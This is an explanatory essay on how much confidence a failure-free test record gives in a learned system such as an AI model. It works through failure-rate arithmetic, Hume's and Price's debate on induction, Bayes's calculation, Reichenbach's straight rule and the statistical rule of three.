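# How far a record without failures justifies confidence in a learned system

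## What a record without failures is, and what is inferred from it

A learned system gets its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows written instructions. Learned systems include a person who has learned from eating bread that it nourishes, a statistical rule fitted to past loans, and a neural network trained on text. A record without failures may mean that every example the system has met fits one regularity, or that the people judging the system have seen it make no mistakes. Philosophers have asked since the eighteenth century how much confidence such a record justifies, and whether it can ever justify certainty. Engineers who certify aircraft software and companies that release AI models now face the same question in practice.

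Suppose a company tests a system 3,000 times before release and sees no failure. After release, the system will handle 1,000,000 requests. A failure is a case that breaks the regularity in question, for example when the system shows one customer's address to another, which it must never do. The 3,000 tests form a failure-free record, which is a series of n observed cases (here n = 3,000) with no observed failure. The definition says "no observed failure" because a failure can occur without being noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to method in medicine, advises reviewers of drug trials in which no serious harm was seen to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

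Real records are often shorter, in proportion to later use, than the one in this example. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual test set for a language model at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) describes a similar gap for airliners, where tests before certification might supply about 1,000 flights and all the aircraft of one type may later make between 100 million and a billion.

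### Three conclusions from one record

Someone who looks at the 3,000 clean tests might draw any of three conclusions. The next-case claim is that the next request will not be a failure. The second conclusion is that the failure rate p, the unknown chance that a single case is a failure, is low. The all-cases claim, which philosophers call a universal generalization, is that no case will ever be a failure. In everyday reasoning, people move between these conclusions without noticing. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* uses an old example to distinguish a claim about the next case from a general one. The fact that bread has nourished people so far seems to justify both the expectation that the next similar piece will nourish and the claim that bread of this sort generally does.

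Some of these conclusions can be true and others false for the same system. If p is one in 100,000, every case carries the same risk, and no outcome influences another, the next request succeeds with probability 0.99999. The chance of getting through N cases without a failure is that number multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. For the 3,000 tests, this is about 0.97. For the million requests, it is about 0.000045, or one chance in 22,000, and the company should expect around ten failures. So the next-case claim is nearly certain and the failure rate is low by most standards, but the all-cases claim is almost surely false.

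| Failure rate p | Next case succeeds | System passes 3,000 tests | No failure in 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.0% | effectively 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 74.1% | effectively 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 97.0% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.7% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.99999% | 99.97% | 90.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The record is evidence against the failure rate in the top row. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass all 3,000 tests only one time in twenty, and the usual 95% confidence bound, roughly 3/n, gives that same rate. The record does little to distinguish between the lower rates. Systems that fail once in 100,000 cases, once in ten million cases or never would all very probably pass every test, but their chances of getting through a million uses without a failure range from almost zero to certainty.

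The same effect occurs in very short records at much higher failure rates. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a test in which each model answered each prompt three times. In 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three answers was a failure. But if a model fails on a prompt one time in ten, three answers will all be free of failures 73% of the time.

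Jones and colleagues drop the assumption of equal risk and give each query its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one failure is then one minus the product of each query's probability of not failing. Most of that chance can come from a few dangerous queries or from a great many queries that each carry a tiny risk.

The all-cases claim also does not strictly require a failure rate of zero when the number of uses is fixed. A system that fails on average once in a million cases has a better than one-in-three chance of completing a million uses without failure. But for any failure rate p above zero, the chance of completing N uses without failure, (1 − p)^N, shrinks towards zero as N grows. Over unlimited use, only a fault-free system, one whose failure rate in its intended use is exactly zero, can be expected to meet the claim.

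Some users need something close to the all-cases claim. Rushby and colleagues explain that, for commercial aircraft, no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. A low failure rate per flight does not meet that requirement, because there are so many flights. They also point out that a regulator only needs to be confident at certification about, say, the first six months of a small fleet, and those months then add to the record.

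### Practical certainty and probability one

In a book published in 1713, after his death, Jacob Bernoulli called a thing morally certain when its probability falls short of certainty by an imperceptible amount. In a passage quoted in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016), he adds that "necessity and custom" demand that people treat the morally certain as certain, and that it would be useful if the authorities fixed a limit for moral certainty.

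*The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) describes other proposed limits. The naturalist Buffon counted an event with probability 9,999 in 10,000 as morally certain. The mathematician Émile Borel considered a probability negligible at one in a million on the human scale, 10^−15 on the terrestrial scale and 10^−50 on the cosmic scale. With a failure rate of one in 100,000, the next-case claim meets Buffon's limit but misses Borel's human-scale limit by a factor of ten.

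No fixed threshold for confidence suits every case, because some mistakes do more harm than others. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner observes that people want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Practical certainty is therefore confidence high enough to act on, given what is at stake. If the company earns one euro from every request that goes well, a failure rate of one in 100,000 leaves it ahead on average as long as a failure costs less than about 100,000 euros. That rate may be acceptable if a failure means a leaked address, but it would not be if a failure means a death.

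Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 book gave probability its modern axioms, held that one can be practically certain that an event of very small probability will not happen on a single trial. He also warned, in Shafer and Vovk's translation, that when the number of assertions is very large, being practically certain of each one does not allow any conclusion about whether all of them are true. For example, a failure with a probability of one in a million, Borel's threshold, is negligible on any one request, but over a million requests the chance of at least one such failure is 63%.

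Probability one is stronger than a very high probability, but it still does not make exceptions impossible. Kolmogorov noted that an event of probability zero need not be impossible and may still occur in a long enough series of trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) separates psychological certainty, the state of being supremely convinced, from epistemic certainty, which a belief has when it has the highest possible standing as knowledge. A tester who has watched 3,000 successes may well feel certain, but whether the tests justify assigning probability one to the all-cases claim is a separate question.

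### The learner and the assessor

A learner and its assessor both generalise from failure-free records. The learner extends a regularity in its data to new cases. The assessor, who may be a tester, a regulator or a customer, infers that the learner will continue to behave well.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the learner's task with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. The learner has tried six kinds and found none tasty. A learning algorithm takes those six labelled examples and returns a rule that labels all eight kinds, including the two untried ones. Four different labellings of those two fit the data equally well, so the algorithm has to go beyond the data to choose one. The standard measure of its success is the probability that its rule mislabels a fresh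 example, which is the failure rate if a wrong label counts as a failure.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) describes the assessor as someone who watches software respond to a random sequence of demands and wants to become confident that its unknown probability of failure on a demand is small enough. The assessor's inference has the same form as the learner's, since both go from observed cases without an exception to unobserved cases, so an argument for or against that inference applies to both.

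A learner generally has its examples and the assumptions its designers built into the method, while an assessor can also choose the tests, read the requirements and inspect the code. In aviation this other evidence is extensive. Rushby and colleagues report that the software standard DO-178C lists 71 assurance objectives for software at level A, which has the most stringent failure requirements, and 26 at level D. An assessor needs such evidence because a clean record can have unwelcome explanations. For example, the tests may be so alike that a system which passes one will pass them all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that failure-free results help an assessor only when combined with further evidence that rules out such explanations.

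The two records can also differ. A network may train on a million examples without an exception and still fail an assessor's tenth test, because it learned a different rule from the one its makers intended. A learner whose data were full of exceptions may pass 3,000 of an assessor's tests without a failure.

### The statistical terms

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before taking the record into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The change from one to the other depends on how probable the record is under each rival hypothesis. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers 520 clean tests and two candidate failure rates, one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. The clean result is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, so the odds on the higher rate are multiplied by 0.77, and an assessor who gave it a 50%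 probability now gives it about 44%. With 3,000 clean tests, the factor is 0.22 and the posterior is about 18%. If the rivals are instead one failure in 100,000 and no failures ever, 3,000 clean tests give a factor of 0.97 and lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 49.25%.

Someone who gives a prior probability of exactly one to the claim that a system succeeds in all cases gives every possible failure a probability of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* states the rule for updating only for evidence that had a positive probability beforehand, so the rule cannot be applied when the first failure occurs. Some Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, therefore require a positive probability for whatever is possible, a condition called regularity.

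Cases are independent when the outcome of one leaves the probability of the others unchanged. They are exchangeable when their order makes no difference to their joint probability. The difference matters because an assessor does not know the failure rate. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a system never fails and that it fails half the time. The first test then has a 3/4 probability of success. If it succeeds, the probability that the second succeeds rises to 5/6, because a success is more likely from a system that never fails. The tests are therefore not independent for this assessor. If they were, the assessor could learn nothing from the record about the next case. The tests are still exchangeable, because a success followed by a failure has the same probability, 1/8, as a failure followed by a success. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who judges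 an infinite series of cases exchangeable reasons exactly as if the cases were independent with a fixed, unknown failure rate, over which that person has a prior.

Real tests often fall short of this. If the company's 3,000 tests are 30 questions in 100 wordings each, the record's effective size may be closer to 30 than to 3,000. Salako warns that an assessor who ignores even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make dangerously optimistic claims.

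Finally, the test distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in testing, and the deployment distribution describes how often it occurs in real use. Suppose one real request in 1,000 comes in a language that the tests left out, and the system fails on one in 100 of those but never on anything else. Its failure rate is then one in 100,000 in deployment but zero in testing, and three million more tests of the same kind would not reveal the fault. A system's failure rate therefore depends on its circumstances. Kaur makes a similar point about safety tests of AI models, where changing how testers draw out or score harmful answers changes the measured rate even though the model stays the same.

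### The problem of induction

Every inference described here assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. David Hume asked in 1739 what could justify that assumption. Logic cannot prove it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and experience cannot support it without circularity, because any argument from experience already relies on it. This is the problem of induction, and it applies equally to the eater of bread, the oatmeal learner and the software assessor. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as "in essence, automated induction" and says that its enormous practical success has not removed the problem.

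## Hume on uniform experience, and Price's reply

In Section 4 of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume returned to the problem of induction, arguing that no reasoning justifies our expectation that the future will resemble the past. In Section 10 he writes that a wise person treats exceptionless experience as a "full proof" of what will happen next. The two claims seem hard to reconcile. Richard Price, a minister who also wrote an early classic of actuarial science, replied in the 1760s that such experience never amounts to proof, and he used a new mathematical result to calculate how much confidence it justifies.

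### The sceptical argument

Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of the *Enquiry*, reaches his conclusion in steps.

1. Some truths, such as those of geometry, hold whatever exists in the world. Everything else is a matter of fact, and the opposite of a matter of fact is always conceivable. There is no contradiction in supposing that the sun will not rise tomorrow.
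2. To reach a matter of fact beyond what they now perceive or remember, people reason from cause and effect. Someone who believes that a friend is in France might point to a letter from the friend.
3. People learn about causes and effects only from experience. Adam could not have worked out from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would drown him.
4. Every conclusion from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past. A person who expects the next loaf to nourish assumes that bread of the same colour and texture has the same hidden power.
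5. Only demonstration, as in geometry, or reasoning from experience could support that assumption.
6. Demonstration cannot support it, because a change in the course of nature is conceivable. Something might fall from the clouds that resembles snow in every other way but tastes of salt.
7. Reasoning from experience cannot support it either, because all such reasoning already relies on it.

Hume concludes that reasoning is not what takes people from past cases to future ones.

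Hume supports this by noting that people become confident only after many uniform trials. Yet he thinks reason would draw the same conclusion from one instance as from a hundred exactly like it, and he writes that he can neither find nor imagine a process of reasoning that would conclude more from the hundred.

Hume also anticipates the reply that repeated success reveals a hidden power in the object. He answers that experience with past loaves shows at most that those loaves had the power to nourish at that time. The hidden nature of bread could change while its colour and texture stayed the same.

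### Custom, proof and probability

Hume still thinks people should learn from experience, and writes that only "a fool or madman" would dispute its authority. He is satisfied with the inference when he has to act, but as a philosopher he wants to know what it rests on.

Hume's answer, in Section 5, is custom, or habit. A person who has often seen flame and heat together comes to expect heat on seeing flame, whether or not any argument supports the expectation. Custom also explains why many instances have more effect than one, since repetition strengthens a habit even when it adds nothing to an argument. Hume approves of this arrangement. He argues that instinct is a safer basis than reason for something on which survival depends, because reason is slow, infants lack it and adults often misuse it.

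The two claims are compatible because they answer different questions. Section 4 is about where the inference comes from. In Section 10, Hume takes the inference for granted and considers how firmly a sensible person should believe its conclusion. A gap remains because custom explains why people expect heat from flame, but habits can be bad, and Section 10 describes what a wise person does. Hume's remark that custom has kept human expectations in line with the course of nature is reassuring, but it is itself a report about the past.

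John Locke divided arguments into demonstrative and probable ones, which makes it only probable that all men must die. Hume thought this too far from ordinary speech, so in a footnote to Section 6 he divided arguments into demonstrations, proofs and probabilities. Proofs are arguments from experience that "leave no room for doubt or opposition". Fire has always burned and water has always suffocated, so we have a proof from experience that they will do so again. Rhubarb has not always worked as a purge, nor opium as a sedative, so their effects are only probable.

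In the tenth section, *Of Miracles*, Hume adds that when evidence is mixed, we should subtract the smaller number of cases from the larger. A hundred cases against fifty leave a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one leave a fairly strong one. A company whose system passes all 3,000 of its tests has a proof in Hume's sense, but a single failure among them would leave it with only a strong probability.

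Hume writes that when past experience contains no exceptions, the wise person expects the event "with the last degree of assurance". For Hume, belief is a feeling that makes an idea more vivid and steady than a fantasy, and contrary cases weaken it. The last degree of assurance is therefore the strongest belief that experience can produce. It still falls short of the certainty of geometry, because the opposite remains conceivable.

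It is less clear whether Hume's assurance is about the next case or all cases. His sentence concerns the future occurrence of "that event", which sounds like a claim about the next case. But his examples include the claims that all men must die and that lead cannot hang in the air unsupported, which are about all cases. He moves between the two kinds of claim without comment, and Price's criticism is strongest where they differ.

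### What "full proof" means

Earman reads Hume literally in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). If a proof leaves no room for doubt, then enough uniform experience gives a law of nature a probability of one, and an exception to the law, which Hume calls a miracle, has a probability of zero. Earman calls this argument "very simple" and "very crude".

Earman's main objection to giving an exception a probability of zero is that it would end inquiry, because no later evidence could raise that probability. His example is the proton. Physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons and have never verified that one decayed. If this made them certain that protons never decay, they would have no reason to spend money on experiments to detect decay, but they do spend it.

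Millican, in *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (2013), replies that Hume never meant that a proof confers a probability of one. He reads a Humean proof as a strong argument from uniform experience that gives full assurance on its own but can be outweighed by a stronger argument. Hume's argument in Section 10 depends on a contest of "proof against proof", in which very good testimony opposes a well-established law and the stronger side wins. This contest would make no sense if each proof conferred a probability of one. Millican also cites a letter of 1761, in which Hume writes that a proof from invariable experience "implies no doubt". Earman quotes these words to explain his reading but omits the end of the sentence, where Hume adds that proofs come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker one.

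The omission is less damaging than it sounds, because Earman quotes the missing words a few pages later and builds a dilemma on them. If proofs can be outweighed, their conclusions have a probability below one, so a proof differs from a strong probability only in degree and Hume has no special barrier against miracles. Millican, in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (2025), largely accepts the point about degree. He expects that enough probable arguments could together outweigh a single opposing proof. The philosopher Don Garrett defends a stricter reading, in which a proof overrides any competing probability, but Millican answers that a believer in miracles can reasonably refuse to accept that rule.

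Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, rejects the terms of the debate, arguing that Hume was not using mathematical probability at all. He places Hume in an older tradition that graded evidence without numbers. Medieval lawyers treated two witnesses as full proof and one as half proof, and English courts still do not put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt". On this scale, full proof corresponds to moral certainty. The lowest grade means only that proof is lacking, whereas a mathematical probability of zero means that a claim is practically ruled out.

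One of Vanderburgh's arguments fails because it assumes that an event of probability zero is logically impossible, and Kolmogorov noted that it need not be. Vanderburgh concludes that Hume could not have given miracles a probability of zero, since Hume thought the opposite of any matter of fact conceivable. Vanderburgh also discusses an example of Hume's that better supports this conclusion. If reliable historians all over the world agreed that the earth was once dark for eight days, Hume would accept the report and look for a natural cause. He could not accept it if he gave probability one to the regular return of daylight.

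Hume's text therefore supports Millican's and Vanderburgh's readings over Earman's. Their readings clear him of the charge of dogmatism but make his answer less useful to someone deciding how far to trust a record. If full proof is only very strong evidence, an assessor needs to know how strong it is after 3,000 cases and how much stronger after 30,000. Hume gives no method for working this out and, if Vanderburgh is right, would not have wanted one.

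### The Indian prince

In a story told by Locke, the Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes became so hard in winter that an elephant could walk on it, and the king concluded that the ambassador was lying. The story was awkward for Hume because the king had a long record of seeing only liquid water, and he used it as Hume seemed to recommend, to reject testimony that was true.

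Hume added his own version, about an Indian prince, to the 1750 edition of the *Enquiry*. He writes that the prince "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first reports of frost, and that it naturally took very strong testimony to persuade him. In a later note, Hume explains that the prince's record did not cover cold climates. The people of Sumatra have always seen water liquid in their own climate, but they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they cannot reasonably be positive about what happens to it there. Taking water into such cold is a new experiment, "the consequence of which is always uncertain".

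The prince also could not have worked out the answer from milder weather. Water stays fully liquid as it cools to its freezing point and then turns hard, so a record that stops a few degrees above that point contains no sign of what happens below it.

The two halves of Hume's verdict are consistent if the prince only withheld belief. He had no good reason to accept a strange story from a few strangers, but his experience did not justify declaring it false, which is what Locke's king did.

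Earman objects that this diagnosis proves too much, because no two situations are alike in every respect. If every difference counted, no record would support any conclusion about a new case. If only relevant differences count, we need further experience to find out which ones are relevant. The prince had in effect assumed that temperature made no difference to whether water stays liquid, which was true within the range he knew.

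Earman also thinks the prince had better evidence than Hume allows. The prince must have seen steam condense and molten metal solidify as they cooled. These were other substances, but they showed that cooling can change a material's state, which gave him some reason to take the ambassador seriously. This seems right, and it softens the objection, because people often have some idea which differences might matter even when their record covers only one side of them. Hume's note gives no rule for identifying those differences, but it correctly locates the prince's mistake, since more years of watching warm rivers would have lengthened his record without giving him any evidence about ice.

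### Price's die

Price attacked Hume's argument in *Four Dissertations* (1767), parts of which Earman reprints. Hume thanked him warmly, called Price's way of putting the matter "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", and asked for more time to consider it. According to Earman, nobody knows what Hume decided.

Price first denies that learning from experience is mysterious. Suppose a person draws slips of paper from a lottery wheel with unknown contents, and a hundred slips in a row are white. The person will infer that the wheel probably holds more white slips than black, and so will expect another white one. Price considers this an act of reason that can be explained without habit. He argues that people expect the course of nature to continue because they see that its constancy must come from something fixed in its causes.

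Price then asks how far the inference goes, using the example of a die-like solid whose number of faces and make-up are unknown. Someone throws it a million times, and it always lands on the same kind of face. Price agrees that this is a strong reason to expect that face on the next throw, though it is not certain to appear. But he writes that the record does not give "even the least probability" to the claim that the die will never show any other face.

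His reason is that other dice would explain the record too. A die with 1,600,000 faces of the usual kind for every different one would have about a 54% chance of showing only the usual kind in a million throws. Price argues that there are infinitely many such dice, and that a die with only the usual kind of face is just one possibility.

### The calculation

The figures behind this come from Thomas Bayes, another minister and a friend of Price. After Bayes died, Price found a mathematical essay among his papers and sent it to the Royal Society. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) says Price presented it on 23 December 1763 and it appeared in print in 1764. In his covering letter, Price remarks that people can see by common sense that more experiments give more support, but not how much more.

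In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes seeks the probability that an event's unknown chance of happening lies between any two given values, given how many times it has happened and failed. This requires knowing how probable each value was beforehand, and he proposes to treat all of them as equally likely. Price reports that Bayes came to doubt whether everyone would find this reasonable. In the essay Bayes therefore works with a physical set-up in which the assumption is true by construction.

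He imagines a level table on which a ball is equally likely to stop at any point. Someone throws one ball and draws a line across the table where it stops, then throws a second ball n times and counts a success whenever it stops to the left of the line. The chance of success is the share of the table to the left of the line, and every value of that chance was equally likely because the first ball was equally likely to stop at any point.

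If all n later throws succeed, the first ball must have stopped further to the right than any of them. Each of the n + 1 throws was equally likely to go furthest right, so the probability of this result is 1/(n + 1).

The chance of success is no higher than some value c, such as 0.9, when the line lies within the left-hand fraction c of the table. If all n throws also succeed, all n + 1 throws must have stopped within that fraction, which has probability c^(n+1). The first throw must again be the one furthest right, so the probability of both is c^(n+1)/(n + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1), the probability that all n throws succeed, gives c^(n+1). Given n successes, this is the probability that the chance of success is no higher than c. The probability that it exceeds c is therefore 1 − c^(n+1).

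In an appendix to the essay, Price applies this to a person newly brought into the world who sees the sun set and then return. The first sight of the sun only acquaints the person with it, so the return counts as one success. With n = 1 and c = 1/2, the formula gives 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, or odds of three to one that the sun is more likely than not to return on any given occasion. Hume had used the same imaginary newcomer in Section 5 to argue that someone without long experience could infer nothing.

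After ten successes, the probability that the chance of success exceeds 1/2 is 1 − (1/2)^11, or 99.95%. The probability that it exceeds 0.9 is only 69%. For ten trials, Price calculates the probability that the odds of success lie between two to one and sixteen to one. Those odds correspond to chances of 2/3 and 16/17, so the probability is (16/17)^11 − (2/3)^11. Price gives 0.5013, slightly below the correct figure of 0.5018.

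For the million throws, Price finds a probability of 0.5105 that the odds in favour of the usual face are better than 1,400,000 to one, and 0.4647 that they are better than 1,600,000 to one. The probability is one half somewhere between those odds, so he writes that the die probably has about a million and a half faces of the usual kind for each of the others. He adds that a different face would probably turn up within another 1,600,000 throws. On his assumptions, the chance of that is about 62%, by a formula that Laplace later made famous as the rule of succession.

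The table applies Price's formula to several records, including the company's 3,000 tests, and restates the results as failure rates.

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.2% | 0.0002% | 0% |
| 10 | 69% | 1.1% | 0.001% | 0% |
| 3,000 | over 99.99% | 95% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 63% | 0% |

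### How much of Hume survives

Price's case against certainty is sound, and it does not depend on Bayes's assumption about equal chances. A die that shows a different face on average once in 1,600,001 throws will often produce a million throws without an exception, so the record alone cannot rule out such a die, whatever someone believed beforehand. If Earman reads Hume correctly, this refutes Hume. If Millican's reading is correct, Hume had already conceded that a proof can fail, and Price's contribution is to separate the claim about the next case from the claim about all cases, which Hume conflated.

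Price's argument is weaker when he goes further and denies the all-cases claim even the least probability. The zeros in the last column come from his treating all chances as equally likely, not from the record. This spreads the prior probability evenly over infinitely many values, so any single value, including a failure rate of exactly zero, starts with a probability of zero, and no number of successes can raise it. Earman objects that Hume's rule, as he reads it, makes exceptions incredible. Price's rule has the opposite defect, because it makes them inevitable. Earman points out that the laws of probability do not require this result. Someone who initially gives some positive probability to a die having only one kind of face can become more and more confident of it as the throws accumulate.

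Price also partly answers Hume's puzzle about numbers. Hume could not imagine reasoning that would draw more from a hundred instances than from one, but the formula is an example of such reasoning. After one success, the odds that the event is more likely than not to happen are three to one, and after a hundred they are more than 10^30 to one.

The circularity that Hume identified in Section 4 remains. Bayes's calculation assumes that every throw has the same chance of success, so past throws are evidence about later ones. The calculation does not show that a real die, or the sun, will keep the same chance tomorrow. Price appeals to something fixed in the causes of things, but Hume had anticipated a similar reply, and his answer still applies because hidden causes might change while appearances stay the same. Price half admits this when he writes that secret causes may sometimes interrupt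 the ordinary course of nature.

Both men's arguments still support high confidence about the next case, provided it resembles the earlier ones. Price states this condition when he discusses Locke's king. He advises people to make sure, before they argue from experience, that nothing is missing "to render the cases, from which we argue, perfectly alike". For the company, the 95% in the table applies to requests like the ones it tested, not to requests in a language the tests left out.

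## The straight rule and frequentist confidence bounds

Price's figures depend on the assumption that, before any throws, every chance of success was equally likely. Frequentists try to avoid such assumptions. They define the probability of an event as its frequency in a long series of cases, and they estimate it from the record alone. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used this idea in 1938 to answer Hume. Statisticians use it to put an upper limit on the failure rate of a system that has not yet failed.

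### Reichenbach's wager

Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, agrees with Hume that nobody can prove a conclusion drawn from past cases. But he thinks Hume was wrong to demand such a proof. He compares someone who relies on induction to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. The doctor is justified in operating even though the operation may fail.

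The method Reichenbach defends is now called the straight rule. If m of the first n cases were failures, the rule estimates the failure rate as m/n, and the estimate changes as new cases arrive. If a coin lands heads, heads, tails, tails, the successive estimates of the rate of heads are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2.

His defence relies on the idea of a limiting frequency. A series has one if, for any margin, however small, the observed frequency eventually stays within that margin of the same fixed value. The argument has three steps.

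1. Either the series has a limiting frequency or it does not.
2. If it does, the observed frequency will eventually come as close to the limit as anyone likes and stay there. Someone who follows the straight rule will therefore end up with the right value, to within any chosen margin.
3. If it does not, there is no limit for any rule to find.

Reichenbach concludes, without assuming that nature is uniform, that people lose nothing by following the straight rule and may gain a great deal. Each estimate is a wager, which he calls a posit, and people correct it as they see more cases. Hume's example of nourishing bread is the special case in which the limiting frequency is 1.

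In a failure-free record, m is zero, so the straight rule gives a failure rate of 0/n, which is zero for every n. The company would estimate after one test that its system never fails, and the other 2,999 tests would not change the estimate. The estimate therefore does not reflect how many tests the system has passed, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to release it.

A limiting failure rate of zero would not establish that a system succeeds in all cases either. Suppose a system fails only on its 10,000th case, its 100,000th, and every further power of ten. Its failure rate approaches zero, but it never stops failing.

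### Rival rules and the long run

Many other rules also reach the limit. Henderson explains that we can make one by adding a correction to the observed frequency, as long as the correction shrinks to zero as the number of cases grows. After 3,000 clean tests, a correction of 1/n gives an estimated failure rate of one in 3,000, or about 333 failures in a million uses, while a correction of 1,000/n gives one in three. Both corrections shrink to zero, so Reichenbach's argument supports these rules as much as his own. For every estimate the company might want after 3,000 tests, there is a rule that reaches the limit and gives that estimate.

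Reichenbach knew this, and replied that the straight rule is simpler to use and carries the smallest risk, and that the choice matters little because all these rules lead to the same limit. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, adds that the rivals work only because they gradually approach the straight rule. These are reasonable grounds for preferring the straight rule for convenience, but they do not show that its estimate after 3,000 tests is closer to the truth than a rival's.

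The other main objection is that the argument guarantees nothing after any finite number of cases. A system might pass 3,000 tests and then fail every time after that. The straight rule's estimate of the failure rate would eventually reflect this, reaching 99.7% after a million cases, but by then the system would have failed 997,000 times.

Briesen does not think this objection is fatal. He argues that it reflects the open-endedness of science, in which nobody ever knows that the limit has been reached. Psillos and Stergiou, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, argue that a method that fails in the long run cannot be reliable in the short run, so convergence is at least a minimum requirement. Both replies seem right, but an assessor needs more than convergence.

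The comparison with the operation also assumes that the patient has no better option. Briesen points out that people who want to avoid false beliefs can suspend judgement, and that Reichenbach's defence works only where they have to predict for practical reasons. Henderson reports a similar objection from the philosopher Marc Lange, who notes that trying a method may have drawbacks. Unlike the patient, the company can keep testing or decide not to release the system.

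The objection Briesen considers most damaging is that a clairvoyant might predict each event correctly even if events had no limiting frequency, so the straight rule could fail without every other method failing. Reichenbach answered that people would need induction to check the clairvoyant's track record. This shows that induction is useful for judging methods of prediction, but not that people should use it to predict the events themselves. Gerhard Schurz later developed the idea of judging methods by induction into a strategy that weights them by their past success. Henderson reports that this strategy does as well in the long run as the best of the methods, provided there are finitely many.

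### Salmon's attempt to single out the rule

Reichenbach's former student Wesley Salmon rejected the appeal to simplicity. We can use simplicity to choose between descriptions that agree about everything observable, but the rival rules give different estimates from the same record. Salmon (1963) argued instead, in *On Vindicating Induction*, that the alternatives to the straight rule lead to contradictions.

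He first required that a rule's estimates never be negative and that, for any record, the estimates for all possible outcomes add up to one. These requirements exclude the rule that adds 1/n to the failure frequency, because after a record of only failures that rule would give a failure rate above one.

He also required that an estimate should not depend on the language used to describe the evidence. A rule that adds one imaginary case of each possible outcome to the record, as Laplace's rule of succession does when there are two outcomes, fails this requirement. If the outcomes are "success" and "failure", the estimated failure rate after 3,000 clean tests is 1/3,002. If the company instead distinguishes leaked addresses from leaked telephone numbers, there are three outcomes, and the estimated rate for both kinds of failure together is 2/3,003, almost double the first estimate from the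 same tests. The straight rule gives zero under either description.

For a while Salmon thought these requirements were enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, they eliminated many rivals to the straight rule, including every other rule in a well-known family that Rudolf Carnap had described. In *Salmon's Vindication*, Hacking (1965) showed that singling out the straight rule takes stronger versions of both requirements and a third condition, that the order of the observed cases does not affect the estimate.

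This third condition is exchangeability. A Bayesian can adopt it as a judgement, but for a frequentist it is a factual assumption about the series, and it would be false of a machine that wears out. Reichenbach meant his rule for people who have not yet made any inductions and so have no evidence for the assumption. In 1991 Salmon proposed that they adopt it as a hypothesis and test it later. This seems only to postpone the difficulty, because any such test would again require them to infer from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers.

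Even if Salmon had fully justified the straight rule, his result would have been of little use to the company, because it is the one rule that gives a failure rate of zero after a single test without a failure.

### An upper bound on the failure rate

Statisticians usually keep zero as their single best estimate after a failure-free record, but they add an upper bound to show how high the true failure rate might be. The textbook margin of error does not work here. It is proportional to the square root of f(1 − f)/n, where f is the observed failure frequency and n is the number of trials, so it is zero whenever f is zero.

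The bound comes instead from (1 − p)^n, the probability that a system with failure rate p passes all n tests, which falls as p rises. For a 95% bound, statisticians find the rate at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is

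p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits it to medical statisticians writing in 1981 and 1983 and calls it very accurate for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 50 times without a death should not report a risk of zero, because the record is compatible with a risk of up to about 6%.

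For the company's 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.001. A system with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The tests do not rule out a system that bad at the 95% level, but the bound is not a forecast of 1,000 failures.

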